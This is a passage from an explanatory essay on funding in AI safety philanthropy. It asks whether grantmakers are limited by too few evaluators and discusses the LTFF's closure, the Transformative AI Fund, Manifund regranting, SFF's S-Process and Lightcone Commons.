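- More money would do some good, but less than Coefficient's bar required.
- The group had only recently become able to use more, and Coefficient couldn't recheck every grantee every few months.
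- The group was waiting for Coefficient to consider a renewal or a larger grant, and no one had time to do it soon.

More evaluators would help with the last two reasons, and a lower bar would help with the second. Neither would do much for a group that wants independence from its largest funder. Muehlhauser didn't say how common each reason was, so we can't tell from his list whether Coefficient should hire more evaluators or lower its bar. He also declined to discuss the five organisations individually. Julia Wise, another commenter, noted that Coefficient had funded almost all of them, most within the past year.

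The list weakens Alexander's dilemma. SFF can do good by topping up groups that Coefficient has no time to recheck, which may be fairly easy. Finding a founder for a project that doesn't exist yet is much harder. Much of the new staff's time was meant for that harder work, so the hiring round would do less to clear the existing queue than the headline suggested. Alexander's point still applies to the queue. If part-time evaluators can pick reasonable grants among established groups in a month or two, Coefficient could probably approve more of its renewals on lighter checks. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient tell SFF which of the four reasons applied to each applicant, so that SFF could focus on the groups Coefficient had only lacked time to consider.

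Coefficient could have been short of candidates when it extended its deadline "due to insufficient applications", even though it eventually received over 1,500. The commenter who posted its rejection email, which gave that count, concluded that the bottleneck was imaginary. But the count includes everyone who applied after the extension, and probably applicants to the biosecurity team, which was hiring at the same time. More importantly, the total is weak evidence of how many candidates were strong. If one applicant in 100 meets the standard, 1,500 applications yield 15 possible hires, and a funder with only 500 applications by the first deadline has good reason to wait for more.

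According to the email, the candidates who stood out had meaningful prior exposure to AI safety, biosecurity or a related field, proposed good projects to fund, and did well on a short written assignment. The appeal would have been fairer if it had stressed these criteria, because "insufficient applications" encourages anyone to apply. If each of the 1,500 applicants spent four hours applying, they spent 6,000 hours in total, or about three years of full-time work. Coefficient's staff then had to sort the applications, so the attempt to relieve a vetting bottleneck began with a lot of vetting. A commenter on Alfrink's post guessed in 2019 that the real constraint might be the capacity to manage, mentor and vet grantmakers.

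### Parikh's case for part-time grantmakers

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (August 2026), Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, announced that the fund was closing. He wrote that he didn't think "evaluator hours", the usual diagnosis, were the largest bottleneck to distributing billions of dollars well. He was more interested in whether people in AI safety could notice important considerations that others had overlooked and act on them quickly.

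Parikh thought full-time grantmaking was poor training for this. Full-time grantmakers spend little time building organisations or doing technical work, so they rarely develop a deep understanding of a field unless they already have years of experience. Without that understanding, it is hard to be confident in a promising idea that most people ignore or look down on. Grantmakers' past commitments to the community also make it harder for them to change direction. The LTFF had therefore relied largely on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their time on the kind of work it funded.

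Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, gives some support to this emphasis on judgement. He argued that grantmakers add most of their value by finding or creating projects many times better than the bar, and much less by sorting projects close to it. A $1 million grant to a project ten times as good as the bar adds as much value as $9 million of ordinary grants, while the same grant to a project 10% above the bar adds only as much as $100,000 of them. If he is right, modestly raising or lowering the bar would matter little, and so would hiring people who can process applications but wouldn't recognise an exceptional project.

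Parikh and Kulveit both want decisions to depend on people who know the work. But those people are busy doing it, so a part-time fund can get only a few hours from each. Parikh accepted that dedicated staff were very useful for getting through the small grants the LTFF specialised in. He was also explaining why he and his colleagues were leaving for work they found more valuable, and such departures are another drawback of depending on people with other jobs.

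EA Funds made the opposite choice for the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Lowe Lundin runs it full-time, and the fund was hiring a full-time associate to work with him. EA Funds believed that its Animal Welfare Fund had grown mainly because Karolina Sarek took a full-time role there and hired a strong team. It also expected dedicated staff to give applicants faster and more reliable answers. EA Funds admitted in *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement* that some applicants had waited too long, particularly where its staff were stretched.

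Speed is the part of this plan most likely to work, but it doesn't address Parikh's worry about shallow judgement. Lundin's background partly does, because he co-founded an organisation and led another foundation's AI grants before taking the job. Parikh is also advising the fund. The worry may grow the longer Lundin spends away from other work. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* says that the charity evaluated the LTFF in 2023 and chose to rely on it, but that this conclusion doesn't apply to a fund with new managers and a different remit. The charity has not yet evaluated the new fund.

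## How funders added capacity

Between 2018 and 2026, AI safety funders took on more evaluators, gave individuals their own budgets and built software that lets several donors share one set of evaluations. Alfrink asked for roughly this in 2019, but there is little sign that his post caused any of it.

### How much did the post change?

About 60 later posts and comments link to *EA is vetting-constrained*, the earliest from the day after it was published and the latest from February 2026. Some were appeals for the EA Hotel, which housed people while they worked on their own projects. Others described tests of whether forecasters could predict what small projects would achieve. Commenters also linked to the post in the public question sessions that three of the EA Funds held in 2020 and 2021, so those funds' managers probably knew the argument.

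Links to Alfrink's post don't show that he changed a funder's mind. Eleven days after the post, a proposal for an "EA Projects evaluation platform" linked to it. But Kulveit had already told Alfrink in the comments that he had been working on a similar project for several months and would soon publish a draft. He had also recommended regranting three days before Alfrink's post.

The change that best fits Alfrink's advice came even earlier, between August and November 2018, when the LTFF replaced Beckstead with a committee. A commenter on the 2019 post thought the fund's old preference for established organisations came mostly from Beckstead's lack of time.

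Other funders saw the same shortage in their own work. Around the time of the post, Open Philanthropy changed how it funded organisations that build up effective altruism. A commenter quoted part of its explanation, that it wasn't providing "the level of accountability, oversight and vetting that we ideally would like to". Six years later, Scott Alexander's grants programme received 654 applications and funded 42. He wrote in *ACX Grants Results 2025* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) that some unfunded applicants had great ideas that he couldn't evaluate deeply enough to feel comfortable supporting, though he also blamed conflicts of interest and a lack of money.

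The three biggest changes in 2026 were the LTFF's closure, the launch of the Transformative AI Fund, and Lightcone Commons, a platform on which donors share evaluators. Their announcements don't mention Alfrink's post. He gave the problem a name that people kept using, and he may have made some funders take it more seriously. Crediting him with more would require a funder's own testimony.

### The Long-Term Future Fund after 2018

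The new committee's spring 2019 round was far larger than its first. According to *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), applications had been open for about a month when an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived. The managers reopened applications for two more weeks, voted independently, and then talked until they agreed on $923,150 of grants. They recommended these to CEA, which checked that each grant was legal and practical, and the fund eventually paid out $875,150.

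The surprise donation equaled more than three-quarters of the sum the managers recommended, and they found uses for it within weeks. A shortage of evaluation therefore can't have been the only thing limiting the fund, even though the same committee had left money unspent for lack of time a few months before. The committee may have found uses for the donation so quickly partly by checking less, as Habryka did with his $10,000 grant.

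The managers also explained their choices at unusual length. A commenter on Alfrink's post, who worried that funders were vetting even large organisations too little, called this a substantial step forward. A popular comment on the managers' report linked back to Alfrink's post. Detailed explanations take evaluators' time, but they let other donors reuse the work and readers check it.

By 2022 the fund was handling many more grants. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that between January 2022 and April 2023 it recommended $13.0 million and paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, averaging about $37,000. It accepted 37.4% of all applications, and 50% of those that its managers didn't reject at first glance. These rates imply that the managers rejected about a quarter of applications without a full evaluation. The median response took 29 days. One of Alfrink's start-ups had waited from November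 to March without a decision, but the median doesn't show how long the fund's slowest responses took.

Those sixteen months were exceptional. They account for about two-fifths of the more than 820 LTFF grants that EA Funds counts since 2017, and over a third of the nearly $35 million those grants were worth. The shortage of money after FTX's collapse began partway through the period.

The managers closed the fund in August 2026 with about $3.7 million left. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh cited his doubts about full-time grantmakers and the managers' competing work, which for Habryka was Lightcone Commons. Parikh also wrote that the field needed the LTFF less, since few others made AI safety grants in 2017 but several funders were making many of them by 2026.

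Parikh's remaining reason was legal. The LTFF was part of CEA, and many of the grants he was most excited about carried legal or reputational risk for CEA because they went to individuals, companies or work close to politics. These grants took up a disproportionate amount of time, and he noticed that he was limiting himself to grants CEA could easily handle. He thought CEA's tradeoff was reasonable, but he wanted to make a different one. Alfrink's two hypotheses didn't cover this kind of limit. If a fund has found an excellent project but the fund's host can't easily pay for it, adding an evaluator or lowering the bar doesn't help.

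### The Transformative AI Fund

Parikh argued that EA Funds should not keep the LTFF's name for the fund that followed, the Transformative AI Fund. He thought the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, so a new team using the name would have started with a reputation it hadn't earned. The new fund also has a narrower purpose. It mainly supports technical AI safety and AI governance, and for now it will consider work on biological or nuclear risks only where AI is involved.

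Grants will typically stay under $150,000, with few above $300,000 and none above about $1 million for the foreseeable future, because larger funders already serve established organisations. Applications are always open. EA Funds declined to set a response-time target until it was sure it could meet one. It promised quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026, and asked people to judge the fund by them.

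At first, the fund will probably be shorter of money than of evaluators. It started with about $1 million, mostly from the LTFF, enough for about 23 grants of the LTFF's average size. Lundin and the associate he was hiring, who will spend more than 80% of their time on grantmaking, could investigate far more than 23 applications in a year. EA Funds thinks the fund could spend several times its starting sum on good opportunities, and is trying to raise more. The fund is still part of CEA, so it faces the same legal difficulties, which EA Funds and CEA say they are working to reduce.

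### Regranting

A funder gives a regrantor a budget, and the regrantor looks for projects or reads applications and decides alone which to support. The programme's operator then makes sure each grant is legal and sends the money. After the regrantor has spent the budget, the funder can review the grants and decide whether to provide another budget.

Regranting lets a funder vet a few people once and leave each project to them. Suppose a funder spends 420 hours investigating 14 possible regrantors, or 30 hours on each. If they then make 146 grants, the funder would have needed 4,380 hours to investigate each of those projects for 30 hours. The regrantors still have to evaluate the projects, but they can often do it faster because they may already know the applicants or work in the same area.

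Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists every grant in its regranting programme, which has been running since 2023. By mid-2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects. In the cycle that began in spring 2025, they spent $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget, and the average grant was under $14,000. Some grants were smaller than most institutions would process, such as $600 towards presenting a poster at a conference in Tokyo.

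The eight largest projects still received about $1.1 million, more than half of the cycle's total. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, got $365,000 from five regrantors. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, got $135,000 from four. Marius Hobbhahn gave Lightcone about half of what remained in his budget, though he had meant to fund individuals studying whether AI systems scheme against their developers. He may have found too few of them, or had too little time to look. Other regrantors backed newcomers. Joel Becker, for example, gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, an early-stage group in Sydney.

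Manifund publishes regrantors' reasons for many of these grants but no assessment of what the projects achieved. The record therefore shows that regranting can get small sums to many people, but not whether regrantors choose better than a committee would.

Regrantors may favour people they know. But regranting is quick because regrantors know the applicants, so a programme can't remove this bias without losing some of that speed. Manifund's regrantors partly address the bias by disclosing their connections. When Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone, she stated publicly that her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects. Disclosure lets others discount her opinion, but it doesn't help a founder whom no regrantor has met.

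Regrantors also face the adverse selection that Linch described. When Neel Nanda gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship, he wrote that other funders had overlooked it rather than turned it down. However, a regrantor has to check this for each grant.

The FTX Future Fund ran its own regranting programme in 2022, but FTX collapsed before the fund had much chance to see how the grants turned out and decide whom to trust with more money. Four years later, Young was still asking what had gone wrong. He wanted somebody to collect reports about people's conduct and consider the effects on the whole field, though he worried that this would discourage people from taking part. Chen suggested an "AI safety court" to rule on such allegations. A warning about an applicant may have to reach dozens of regrantors in a regranting programme, rather than a single committee.

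A commenter on Alfrink's post had suggested donor lotteries as a cheaper way to find new evaluators. If 100 donors each put $10,000 into one of ten lotteries, the ten winners have $100,000 each to give away. Each donor has a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten times their contribution, so on average they direct the same amount as before. But only ten people have to evaluate projects, and each has enough money to make careful work worthwhile. The commenter hoped that some winners would learn to be grantmakers. Lotteries pick winners at random, though, so donors have no assurance that the winners have good judgement.

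### Alfrink's proposals of 2021

In 2021, Alfrink commented under his post again, saying that he saw many more new projects and even more unspent money. He now put more weight on communication. He had applied to the EA Meta Fund with a project that he thought had a 20% chance of approval, and the only answer he got was "No". He correctly estimated that this carried about 0.3 bits of information (log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32), less than a third of what a fair coin toss provides. He suspected that people close to grantmakers got funded so often because they could find out what the grantmakers wanted.

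Alfrink proposed training more grantmakers and letting each of them make exploratory grants alone. They should make the first grant generous but short, talk to the recipient before every renewal, and stop funding projects they no longer believed in. People whose funding had ended would have to wait before starting another project on the same terms. Alfrink compared this to his job, where he spent about an hour a month telling his boss how things were going. RAISE had worked the same way near the end, when a funder in Berkeley talked to him about once a month. When the funder stopped paying, Alfrink finally had the information he needed to quit.

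This is regranting with a different kind of vetting. A regrantor normally investigates before paying, while Alfrink wanted the grantmaker to make a small grant first and learn from watching the work. That could be expensive. In the earlier example, investigating saved money on any grant above $3,750, so a first grant of $10,000 would be too large to make without it. The grantmaker would therefore need a quick screen to remove most weak applicants first, unless a few months of work would reveal something that no investigation could.

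Short grants are also harder for founders, who might lose their income after any monthly conversation, and this would add to the uncertainty EA Funds wants to reduce. The plan suits a student testing an idea much better than a group that needs to hire staff.

### The S-Process

Regranting divides a funder's money among evaluators in advance. The S-Process, which Andrew Critch and others developed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), lets funders see the evaluators' choices before dividing the money. Each evaluator enters into the software an estimate of how much good each further dollar would do at each organisation. These values usually fall as a grant grows, because the first $100,000 might keep an organisation running while the next $100,000 pays for something less important. Funders rate the evaluators similarly, by assigning a value to each further dollar that an evaluator directs.

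The software simulates the resulting grants, with the evaluators taking turns to fund the best remaining option by their own ratings. The evaluators then vote on which disagreements to discuss and can change their ratings until the last meeting ends, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's account of a past round. In that round, the funders could also adjust the final amounts.

SFF also gives some individuals budgets for "speculation grants", which they can make quickly before a round. These grants also filter applications, because an application normally needs one to be considered on equal terms with the rest. An evaluator can now admit an application without one, but has to evaluate it personally.

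A few evaluators can direct large sums this way. Lightspeed Grants, a faster programme funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, used about five, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants*. It recommended $9.62 million, or nearly $2 million per evaluator. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reported $34.33 million in recommendations. The organisers had expected that round to distribute $10 million to $20 million.

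In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) described his fourth time as an SFF evaluator. More than 200 applications remained after the filter, and SFF expected each evaluator to spend about 30 hours on the round. That allows about nine minutes per application, with no time for meetings. Mowshowitz spent more than 30 hours, as he always had, and still felt "starved for time". He also thought his choices could have used vastly more money than the round had, so in his experience both evaluators' time and money were scarce, but good projects were not.

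### Lightcone Commons

Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to open the S-Process to anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year. Evaluators no longer have to review every application or attend meetings, so they can stick to subjects they know. They receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform takes another 3%. An evaluator trusted with $1 million would earn $20,000 for at least 40 to 50 hours of initial work. Evaluators earn more by winning funders' confidence, whether or not their grants later succeed.

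Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much they are giving away in the round. Suppose one funder has $2 million to give and another has $1 million. The first wants a project to receive $100,000, and the second wants it to receive $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so the first funder pays about $66,700 and the second about $33,300. The second then pays the last $50,000 alone, which brings its total to about $83,300.

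Without such a rule, each funder has a reason to wait and hope that the other will pay. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* contrasts this with business investment, where investors want to be first because early money buys a larger share of the company. The platform also lets funders simulate the split before committing anything. After approving the final grants, they have two months to pay, and Lightcone bars anyone who misses the deadline from future rounds.

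For projects that can't wait for the next funding round, a funder can give someone a budget to make grants immediately. If one of these "direct grantors" gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards that project $40,000, $10,000 of the award goes back into the grantor's budget and the project receives the other $30,000. If the round awards it nothing, the grantor has $10,000 less for other projects, unless a funder decides to replace some of it.

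Repayment lets a grantor with good judgement reuse the same money repeatedly. It also discourages grantors from backing projects that everyone else thinks are harmful, since grantors who did so would soon run out of money. But a grantor who is right about a project that the evaluators fail to appreciate also loses money. Funders can partly offset this loss by repaying grants that nearly succeeded in the round or by enlarging the budgets of grantors they admire.

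Funders and evaluators on the platform can criticise a grant but can't stop someone else from making it. The platform makes criticism easier to find, because evaluators can comment on one another's work and funders can read most of it before they pay. It also makes applications easier to share. The EA Angel Group had waited about five months to talk to EA Grants about sharing applications, then paused a platform of its own after one person objected. Lightcone Commons began with applications imported from the LTFF, Manifund and another site, grantmaking.ai.

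It is less clear how much evaluation this adds. Lightcone Commons named seven evaluators for its first round, including Habryka, Parikh and Mowshowitz. If each worked 50 hours, they would spend 350 hours on roughly $20 million of grants, though many will probably work more than that. Two of the seven had run the LTFF together, and Habryka selects any evaluators that funders don't bring in. His staff give each application a star rating before the evaluators see it, and a commenter asked how much those ratings would determine where the money went.

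The LTFF planned to put about $2 million into that round, and its own managers would help direct the money. Lightcone waived its fees on this money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter on the LTFF's closure replied that the more important conflict of interest was in choosing who received the grants, since many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing. The commenter thought this was unavoidable in such a small field, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

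The first round was due to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn had offered $10 million if other funders matched it, and Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. The participants had decided on the grants by mid-November 2026, according to the Lightcone Commons site. The projects have had the money for a few weeks at most, so it is too early to tell whether the evaluators chose well.
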